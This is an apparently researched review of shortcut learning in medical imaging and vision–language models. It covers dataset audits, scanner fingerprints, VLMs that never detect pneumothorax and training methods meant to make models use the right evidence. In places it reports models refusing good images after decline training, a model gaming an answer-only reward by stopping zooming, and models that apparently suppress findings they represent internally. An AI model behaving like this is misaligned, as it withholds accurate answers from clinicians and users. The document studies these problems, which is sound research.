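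DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on the new data, and they argue that some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both sets of X-rays. For instance, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help if one sex had more COVID-19 cases. They did not show that the COVID-19 models used sex, so their conclusion is less certain than the drop in performance. Still, because a shortcut can work in both sets, a good score in a new hospital does not prove that a model uses the right evidence.

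These were research models, and Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team built and audited hundreds of them. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, reports that one of the published models they studied, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals. It is unclear whether staff used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave said it was safe to assume that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

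The shortcuts in a dataset depend partly on how it was assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a particular image property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive X-rays from negative ones. Sharpness and contrast both did in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals, which may still contain other shortcuts.

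### Skin lesions and audits of the data

Clinicians sometimes draw on the skin near a mole that worries them. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes a model that learned to associate these markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on images that contained them. The article does not identify the study or the model, or specify whether the 40% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. It also gives the example of a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often places a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth, so a model could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer.

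*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for finding such risks before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues developed it at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, following an earlier version in *Data AUDIT* (2023). G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year the picture was taken.

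The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = H(diagnosis) − H(diagnosis, given the attribute)

where H is a measure of uncertainty. The score also includes a correction for chance. The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can work out the attribute from the image alone. The disease might itself give the attribute away, so where the disease affects how the image looks, the researchers train a separate network for each diagnosis. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high, because it is then both worth using and possible to use.

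Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, leaving out those with missing information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could detect the height and width of the original files even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The original dimensions have nothing to do with cancer, but they probably indicate which camera or clinic the picture came from.

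A utility of 0.05 is low. If an attribute and a diagnosis each split the images in half, the attribute would match the diagnosis about 63% of the time. To test whether such a weak link could do harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an equally informative, always visible artificial mark to the images. They trained a model on these images and tested it on others in which the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. In this worst case, its AUC was about 0.2 lower.

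The audit identifies shortcuts that a model could take, but it doesn't show whether a particular model takes them. A legitimate medical sign may also score highly, so a specialist still has to interpret the results. The audit can only assess recorded attributes. The skin-lesion data had no entries for rulers or skin markings, so the audit could not have listed either as a risk. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for finding important patient subgroups when such records are missing. For chest X-rays, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that screens large collections and suggests which images people should check by hand.

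### Scanners of the same model

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* that using one type of scanner throughout a study does not remove the hardware shortcut. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound waves the tissue gives off in response. The researchers examined four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own traces in the images, from broken sensors, electronic noise and differences in the laser.

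The researchers had images of 295 people from two of the scanners. About half had peripheral artery disease, which affects blood flow to the legs, and the others were healthy. Even after the researchers corrected the images for the known faults, a network could identify the scanner perfectly. It still had an AUC of 0.98 when given a 3 mm by 3 mm patch of tissue.

The team then trained research models to detect the disease, varying the correlation (φ) between scanner and diagnosis. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a φ of 0.5 means that 75% of the patients were on one scanner and 75% of the healthy people on the other. A model trained at this φ did well when the test data had the same correlation, but its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. A model trained without the correlation did about equally well on all the test sets.

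When disease and scanner were completely linked, the models' answers depended only on the scanner. Bias was already visible at a φ of 0.25, or about 62% against 38% in the same example. Bender and colleagues point out that the disease was much harder to detect than the scanner, with an AUC of about 0.77 compared with 1.0, which made the models more likely to rely on the scanner. Their two machines were different versions of the same scanner model, so images from identical ones might differ less.

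### Sex, race and age

Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) reported in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* that a patient's sex can be a shortcut in the same kind of image. In the later study, the corrected images depended more on the scanner (0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on sex (0.103) or the disease itself (0.043).

Networks can also recognise attributes that people would not expect to find in a scan. Drenkow and colleagues cite a 2022 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Gichoya and colleagues on the recognition of patients' race from medical images. They add that predicting such an attribute does not prove that a diagnostic model uses it as a shortcut, so their audit measures utility separately. In the skin-lesion collection, skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility, so using it would not help a model guess the diagnosis. The model could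 still be less accurate for some skin colours, for example if it was trained on few examples of them.

Attributes such as sex and race can also affect predictions indirectly, through features correlated with them. Drenkow and colleagues audited medical notes from Johns Hopkins for two tasks in which the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than race or sex. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat patients differently by sex or race without using either directly.

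Differences in accuracy between groups are hard to interpret when the groups have different diseases. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, avoided this problem by selecting the same number of chest X-rays for every combination of sex, age band, finding and correct answer. They found large differences in accuracy between diagnoses in the vision–language models they tested. They found no clear difference by sex or age, although they could have missed a gap of less than about five percentage points.

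### Models that always rule out a collapsed lung

Kale and Bajwa audited five small VLMs that anyone can download. They asked the models 6,048 yes/no questions about seven X-ray findings and told them to explain their reasoning briefly. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax, so they were right about the 432 X-rays without one and wrong about the 432 with one.

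The models' explanations were specific. On one X-ray with a pneumothorax, Qwen said that the lungs appeared fully inflated, with none of the clear space that a pneumothorax would produce beside the lung. The same statement would be true of a healthy patient's X-ray and would support the correct answer. But because the model also says this about collapsed lungs, the statement gives a doctor no reason to believe that the model checked. Comparing GPT-4V's explanations with the images exposed many of their flaws, but that method would miss this one, because the explanation for a correct negative matches the image.

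Qwen missed every pneumothorax with all four prompts that Kale and Bajwa tried, so the failure did not come from a particular wording of the question. When HuatuoGPT had to answer in one word, it found 79% of nodules but only 6% of pneumothoraces, and its false alarms about nodules rose about as much as its correct detections. Kale and Bajwa also tried full-resolution images on 100 positive X-rays, but these did not help. A version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters found 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both models again found none of them, not even the 144 largest.

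The results varied widely between models, even related ones. Lingshu-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained further on medical data, found 67% of the pneumothoraces in the first dataset and 86% in the second. It also wrongly reported one in 25% of the healthy X-rays in the second dataset. HuatuoGPT is also based on Qwen2.5-VL and had medical training too, so medical training alone does not explain the difference.

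The paper's title fits the most accurate model better than the two failing ones. On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, HuatuoGPT and Qwen had overall accuracies of 53% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. MedGemma-4B's 70% is more misleading, because the model found only 38% of the pneumothoraces and wrongly reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on 68% of the X-rays without it. Overall accuracy is more misleading when a disease is rare. If one patient in 20 has a pneumothorax, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time.

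Kale and Bajwa also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal values to predict whether a pneumothorax was present. On the second dataset, it had an AUC of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT, so they argue that the models represent the finding internally but suppress it in the answer. The evidence for this is mixed. In the first dataset, the classifier did much worse on X-rays without a chest drain, which suggests it was partly detecting drains. The radiologists' outlines in the second dataset confirm the pneumothorax but do not rule out a drain beside it. In the first dataset, how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" over "no" ranked the X-rays poorly, with AUCs of 0.59 and 0.64, so changing the threshold for "yes" would not have made either model a good detector.

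*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, a study of intensive-care X-rays, reports a similar failure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so always giving the same answer scores 0.5. For findings related to pneumothorax, the models averaged 0.500 on both good and poor images, while the doctors averaged 0.773 and 0.986. These figures are imprecise because there were few positive cases.

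VLMs' correct answers about normal anatomy may also come from prior knowledge of typical anatomy rather than from the image. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 VLMs on 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Because nearly everyone has two separate kidneys, a model that answers "two" for almost every patient will be right about nearly all of them, whether or not its answer depends on the image.

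Three medical students scored 91% on the typical images and 83% on the rare ones, while GPT-5, the best model on the rare images, fell from 80% to 44%. The largest version of Qwen3-VL scored 25.9% on the rare images, hardly better than the smallest at 25.0%. When Mayer and colleagues mentioned in the prompt that a rare variant was possible, accuracy on those images rose by 4 to 14 points for all but one of the models tested this way, but a large gap remained.

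## Training models to use the right evidence

Removing a shortcut from the training images often fails to stop a model from learning it. For example, covering the metal token on the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied would have left many other regions from which a network could recognise the hospital. Many methods therefore change the quantity that training minimises, or add examples in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. These methods usually need information that ordinary labels don't provide, such as which regions matter or which pictures break the usual pattern. They also need careful testing, because a method can raise a test score without changing the evidence a model relies on.

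### Marking what to ignore

Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss. For pictures *n*, labels *k* and pixels *d*, they minimise

loss = −Σ y(n,k) · log p(n,k) + λ₁ · Σ [A(n,d) · ∂(Σₖ log p(n,k)) / ∂x(n,d)]² + λ₂ · Σ θᵢ²

In the first term, p is the probability the network gives to a label, and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The term is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small, which is a standard way to reduce overfitting.

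The middle term is new. A person supplies the mask A, which is 1 for every pixel the network should ignore and 0 elsewhere. For each masked pixel, the term adds λ₁ times the squared gradient to the loss. Suppose the gradient is 0.03 at a pixel in the brake lights, which the mask covers, and 0.05 at a pixel in the traffic light, which it doesn't. With λ₁ set to 1,000, as in most of the experiments, the first pixel adds 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9 to the loss and the second adds nothing.

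The method does not require large gradients in the relevant region, because a network that predicts confidently from the right evidence may have small gradients everywhere. Developers can't use accuracy on held-out images to choose λ₁ if those images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are similar in size. If λ₁ is much too large, the network does no better than guessing.

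They tried the penalty on the handwritten digits with grey patches, where an ordinary network had scored 55% on the test. When the penalty was applied to the patches, accuracy returned to the level of a network trained on digits without patches. The patches had random shades in the test pictures, so the network must have stopped relying on them. Small gradients alone would have been weaker evidence, because a network's output could change in steps as the patch's shade changes and stay flat around the shades in the training pictures. The network would then have small gradients on those pictures but still depend on the patch.

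Masks take work to make. On small artificial images that two rules could sort equally well, masking the pixels for one rule made the network switch to the other. This took about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also propose a version for when nobody knows which pixels to mask. They train a network, mask the pixels with the largest gradients, and train a second network that must avoid those pixels. They repeat these steps, then let an expert choose among the networks. On the digits, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy.

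In practice, someone has to notice the wrong evidence first. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) had a person do this during training. The model picks a picture, predicts its label and shows a heatmap. If the label is right but the heatmap highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that region. The software then either applies a version of the Ross penalty or adds counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the same label and the marked region scrambled.

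The first test used a simulated user who made no mistakes and pictures of clothing with misleading patches. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per picture and 85% with three. Accuracy was also 85% with the penalty.

They then used the penalty on a network that recognised horses by the source tag. Its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected if the test pictures also contain tags, since the network gives up a cue that works there. But the heatmaps are weak evidence that the network stopped using the tag, because the penalty acts on the same gradients that the heatmaps display. Cutting out the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would be a better test.

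Schramowski and colleagues tested whether correcting a network changed the evidence it used to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. An uncorrected network given images with many wavelengths of light reached 99% balanced accuracy, but it relied partly on the gel under the leaves. Correcting the network lowered its accuracy to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the images, the uncorrected network fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average colour of the background alone, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. The correction therefore changed the evidence the network used, but on ordinary colour images the researchers could not fully remove its reliance on the background.

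### Random regions work just as well

In 2019, two methods, HINT and SCR, applied the same idea to visual question answering. HINT penalises the model if its gradients rank image regions differently from maps of where people looked when answering the question. SCR penalises the model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more. Both methods raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, where answer frequencies differ between training and testing. Their developers attributed the gains to better use of the image.

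In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) checked that explanation by training the same models with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human importance scores, so that the model learned to focus on whatever people had ignored. In two others they used random scores, which stayed fixed in one version and changed with every pass through the data in the other. All the versions started from UpDn, a standard model.

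| Regions the model learned to focus on | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On VQA-CP, the choice of regions made a difference of at most 0.2 points. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. HINT with relevant regions agreed with HINT with irrelevant ones on 89.7% of the questions, compared with 83.6% for UpDn.

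Shrestha and colleagues propose that the extra training worked by disrupting what the model had learned about answer frequencies. Accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points on the training questions, and it also fell on VQA v2, where answer frequencies are the same in training and testing. Nearly all of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, on which accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, it rose by only 0.3 points. "No" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a model can score higher just by answering "no" less often.

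To test this explanation, they dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, correct or not, towards zero. With the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CP, as well as models trained with information about where to look.

HINT slightly changed the model's gradients, raising their rank correlation with the human maps from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 when the regions were random. But the accuracy gain did not depend on this change. The most influential region was one of the three most relevant for only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's. These shares are based on gradients, so they may be wrong about individual answers. The control with random regions avoids that weakness because it compares accuracies, and it shows that the gain on VQA-CP was not evidence of better reasons.

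### Human marks that do make a difference

Ying and colleagues adopted the random control as a test for their own method, VisFIS. It combines the usual training on answers with four further objectives. For the photograph of the road junction, they would work as follows:

- If the model gets only the traffic light, with the other regions blanked out, it should still answer "red".
- If it gets everything except the traffic light, it should spread its probability evenly over the possible answers.
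- The gradients for the other regions should be close to zero.
- The importance it gives to each region should resemble the importance a person gave it.

The researchers used three datasets and divided each so that one test set had different answer frequencies from the training data. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. These are the accuracies with UpDn on the shifted test sets:

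| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Answers, with random regions blanked out | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS with human or known regions | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training when the marked regions were random, so its gains depend on the information in the marks. With the real marks, it raised accuracy on ordinary test questions by 1.2 to 3.0 points, whereas HINT and SCR had lowered it in the earlier study. With LXMERT, a stronger model, the gain on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions was only about one point.

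It is harder to tell how much the reasons improved. When UpDn received only the important objects in the CLEVR-XAI scenes, its accuracy was 48.8% after ordinary training and 76.7% after VisFIS. But training with random regions blanked out, which uses no marks, raised it to 73.6%, so most of the improvement may come from practice with incomplete pictures. The model's importance scores also matched the known ones slightly less closely under VisFIS.

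Ying and colleagues also used about 100 models to test whether such measures of right reasons predict accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary questions correlated with accuracy on shifted ones at 0.86, and adding the measures of right reasons did not improve the prediction. They conclude that these measures may be no better than ordinary accuracy for judging a model's reasoning. That may be too pessimistic, because their shifted data changed how often an answer follows a given wording, whereas the measures assess which objects the model uses. A model could use the right objects when it answers from the image and still rely on the wording when its confidence is low.

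For individual answers, agreement between importance scores and human marks was linked to correctness, but only when the scores were faithful to the model. With the most faithful explanations, answers were correct about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. With unfaithful explanations, agreement made essentially no difference. Training a model to produce heatmaps that match human marks is therefore not enough, because the heatmaps must also be faithful to the model.

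### Balancing the groups

Some methods need no marked regions but require a group label for every picture, such as "waterbird on land". Sagawa and colleagues, who built the Waterbirds dataset, tested group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over *f*: max over groups *g* of average loss(*f* on *g*)

In the cow and camel example, ordinary training leads a model to use the background rule, which is right more often on average, while group DRO leads it to use the shape rule, which does far better in the worst group.

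Group DRO has little effect on a network large enough to fit every training picture, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. With ordinary settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60% to about 77%. When Sagawa and colleagues also penalised large parameters heavily, so that the network could no longer fit every picture, worst-group accuracy reached about 85%. With the same penalty, ordinary training reached about 21%.

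Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found a cheaper method, which they describe in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way and then freeze all of it except the last layer, which turns the features the network has computed into a label. They retrain that layer on a small set with equally many pictures from each group:

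minimise over last-layer weights *w*: Σ over groups *g* of average loss(*w* on *g*)

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to about 93%, while average accuracy fell from about 98% to 94%. (The ordinary network here started with higher worst-group accuracy than that of Sagawa and colleagues.) Since the other layers were frozen, the network must already have contained usable features of the birds, and the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

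These worst-group scores are better evidence of what a network relies on than a higher average would be. A network with at least 85% accuracy in all four groups correctly labels most landbirds and most waterbirds on the same kind of background, so it can't be relying on the background alone. But worst-group accuracy doesn't show which part of the bird the network uses, or whether it uses another shortcut that the groups don't separate.

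Both methods also require someone to know about the shortcut and label pictures for it. For the collapsed lungs, a radiologist had to notice the chest drains and then find them in the X-rays. If a dataset has two shortcuts, balancing the groups for one leaves the other in place.

### Descriptions of parts in place of marked regions

Marking regions by hand is impractical for a model trained on as many pictures as CLIP. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 list visible attributes for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, such as a long tail or a pointed beak for a bird. This produced over 4,000 descriptions but no information about where the attributes appear in a picture.

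Their training method has to infer the locations. It computes a heatmap for each description from how much each patch of the picture contributes to CLIP's output. Training matches pictures with text as usual, but adds two constraints. The highlighted regions for different attributes of the same object must have different representations, so "beak" and "tail" can't both highlight the whole bird. The sum of these representations must also match the category name, which prevents the heatmaps from settling on arbitrary patches.

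Li and colleagues compared the heatmaps with marked bird parts that the training had not used. The overlap averaged 21.9%, versus 14.4% for the original CLIP and 12.1% for a version fine-tuned on the same descriptions without the constraints. For eyes, overlap rose from 3.3% to 15.7%. Without the second constraint, the average overlap was 8.6%, and accuracy at naming bird species fell from 56.0% to 25.8%.

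Across nine sets of pictures, the new model was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the original CLIP and 63.0% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning. Better-placed heatmaps came with higher accuracy in this comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, can increase the share of correct predictions that rest on the wrong part of the picture.

In a control similar to the one with random regions, they had the models classify ImageNet pictures using attribute descriptions, then replaced the descriptions with random strings of characters. The original CLIP did about as well with the random strings (63.3%) as with the descriptions (63.1%), while the new model fell from 70.5% to 68.3%, so its answers depended somewhat on what the descriptions meant. This doesn't establish that the new model recognises a robin by the beak its heatmap highlights. Testing that would require editing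 the beak and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Rewards for correct visual steps

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does little to discourage false descriptions of an image. Uppaal and colleagues cite evidence that training models to reason can make their image descriptions less accurate. An obvious remedy is to reward correct reasoning steps as well, which requires a way to check them.

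A step is easiest to check when it refers to a place in the image. Some models can zoom in on a region before they answer, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, reward them for zooming in on the right one. Their method, ViRL, compares each region the model selects with a reference box around the evidence:

step reward = *b* · sign(overlap − threshold) + bonus for overlap well above the threshold

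where *b* is a fixed amount, so a region that misses the evidence loses as much as one that only just covers it gains. Repeated zooming also carries a penalty. If the final answer is right, the training gives extra credit to the well-placed steps and less to the others. If it is wrong, the badly placed steps get more of the blame.

Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 8,000 questions and tested them on V*, a benchmark about small details in photographs.

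| Training | Correct answers | Zooms on the right region | Zooms per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 28.2% | 2.65 |
| Reward for the answer only | 87.6% | – | – |
| Reward for steps, but equal credit for all | 88.9% | 78.2% | 1.17 |
| ViRL | 90.4% | 87.3% | 1.04 |

When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, it stopped zooming in but still got most of the questions right. Early in training, its zooms often landed in the wrong place and led to wrong answers, so it earned more reward by not zooming. Rewarding it for zooming made it zoom more often, but it didn't choose better regions. Requiring a large overlap with the correct region from the start also made it stop zooming, so ViRL begins with a low overlap threshold and then raises it.

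ViRL clearly changed which regions the model zoomed in on. It is less certain that the answers came to depend on those regions, because the version that never zoomed scored less than three points lower. The model may often answer from the full picture even when it zooms in on the evidence. Replacing the enlarged region with one from a similar picture and checking whether the answer changes would help settle this.

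Written statements are harder to check. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, had Gemini 3 Pro turn the reference answers to 50,248 questions into short criteria, about seven per question. Some concern facts visible in the image, some concern the reasoning and others concern the instructions. A second model checks each response against the criteria, and the reward is

α · (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · weighted share of criteria met

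The training also tries to credit the right part of the text. If a sentence early in the response satisfies a criterion, only the text up to that sentence gets credit for it.

The model that checks the responses receives the text and the criteria but not the image. Suppose the criteria for the road junction require a mention of the lit lamp and rule out mistaking the brake lights for the signal. A response that meets both but adds an invented police officer could still earn full marks, because no criterion mentions an officer. Tian and colleagues report better results with this method than with a reward for the answer alone, especially on questions that depend on visual detail or background knowledge. But the benchmark scores they report don't measure whether the model used the facts it described.

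Other methods reward agreement between steps. In *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a medical model to locate the anatomy, describe the abnormality and then give a diagnosis. The training examples include faulty reasoning followed by a correction, and the reward includes a term for consistency from one step to the next. Steps can be consistent but false, so this term alone wouldn't ensure that the reasoning matches the image. Lin and colleagues report that hallucination fell by over 10 points and localisation became more accurate, which suggests that the model's descriptions improved. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) extends the approach to models that control robots, using a small VLM trained to judge whether the links in their reasoning are consistent.

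*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) instead proposes training the model on examples of sound visual reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. None of these methods by itself ensures that the answer depends on the written steps.

### Training models to decline

A model that describes a missing image needs a different kind of lesson. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the training loss. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, but only by the information the image adds:

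extra loss = H(answer, given the question) − H(answer, given the question and the image)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the image always shows which is right. Ignoring the image adds an average of 1 bit per question to the loss if the wording gives no clue, 0.47 bits if the wording makes one answer 90% likely, and 0.08 bits if it makes one answer 99% likely. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training on them doesn't teach a model how to handle such images.

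The researchers' method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that passes image information to the language model, so that it matches each question with its own image rather than with others. The second shows the model each question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline in the other three cases.

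Ten open models were trained with TIDE in 15 runs, and each was tested on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45.0–88.2% of the missing or wrong images before training and 2.9–18.1% afterwards. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using captions, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overestimated the rates. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind.

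The researchers also checked which training examples were responsible. These figures are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after the second stage alone:

| Training examples | Mirages, blank | Mirages, same kind | Mirages, different kind | Right images refused | Accuracy, right images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
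| Right and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Training on right images alone made mirages almost universal. Practice at refusing unanswerable questions didn't prevent them, so the improvement came from seeing the wrong images rather than from learning to refuse in general. Random wrong images worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

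The drawback is that the model sometimes refuses to answer even when given the right image. In the four full runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. In the run with the fewest mirages, on InternVL3-8B, the model refused 44.3% of the right images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests have a missing or wrong image, in the same mix as in the test. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TIDE would prevent about 7 mirages and cause about 120 more refusals of good images. If 500 requests had a missing or wrong image, it would prevent about 178 mirages and cause about 61 more refusals. Some of the refusals replace wrong answers, and a mirage in a radiology report may do far more harm than a request to send the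 image again.

Developers can adjust the balance between refusals and mirages after training by making the model less likely to start a refusal. In one run, this cut refusals of good images from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and first filter out images unrelated to the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best filters matched TIDE on mirages but left fewer correct answers (38–40% compared with 45%). Prompting the model to abstain when necessary reduced mirages to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of the good images.

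After TIDE training, a model answers a question when shown one picture and refuses the same question when shown another, so its response depends on the image. But a model could learn to check that the picture fits the question and still answer from the wording. TIDE made no clear difference to accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on visual details (56.2% before training, 56.7% after).

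## Whether a record of correct answers justifies trust

A hospital choosing a diagnostic model will usually have good information about how often the model was right and poor information about why. Training can make a model rely more on evidence that people consider right, but it doesn't guarantee this, and the tests of which evidence a model uses also have faults. Some researchers hold that a good record justifies trust however the model works, as it does for many medicines. Others hold that users also need to know the reasons behind a model's answers.

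### What trust can rest on

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust in a model as believing that it will do a particular thing and accepting the risk that it won't. The paper calls the expected behaviour a contract, which might be to detect collapsed lungs in adults at a certain hospital. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's trustworthiness.

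An experimenter can test whether trust in a model is warranted by making the model's predictions worse and seeing whether trust falls. If a doctor trusts a model because of its polished display, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because the doctor would still trust it if its predictions got worse.

Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its record. Trust in the reasoning is warranted only if the user understands how the model actually reaches its answers and judges that process sound. A plausible but unfaithful explanation isn't enough, and neither is a simple, transparent model if the user knows too little about the subject to judge its reasoning. Trust in the record is like trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. According to Jacovi and Miller, it amounts to trust in the evaluation, which has to use cases like those the model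 will later be used on.

### The case for relying on the record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it helps. Evidence that patients do better justifies these treatments. Treatments based on convincing theories, by contrast, have sometimes caused harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

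Defenders of black-box models, whose workings people can't follow, argue that when knowledge of a disease is incomplete, careful testing is better evidence that a diagnostic model can be trusted than an account of how it works. They say that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand leaves more patients undiagnosed. They would limit each model to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate.

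The comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks, because randomised trials measure what happens to the patients who take a drug, whereas researchers have tested many imaging models only on stored images. A drug also works by the same chemistry in another hospital, even if the patients there differ, but a model that relies on recognising one hospital's scanner loses that cue when another hospital uses it.

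In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the argument a philosophical basis, computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish that a process is reliable in this sense: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results are artefacts of the model, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert judgement.

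They also argue that explanations don't remove the need for such evidence. A developer who explains a classifier with a heatmap must then justify trusting the heatmap program, which may be just as hard to understand. This is a good objection to heatmaps, but it is weaker against experiments that edit the image, because a developer can cut out a source tag and rerun the classifier without a second program to explain the first.

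Durán and Jongsma are less opposed to examining reasons than their argument suggests. Their test for artefacts is partly a test of what a result depends on. They also call transparency necessary at one point, although they say elsewhere that reliabilism doesn't require it.

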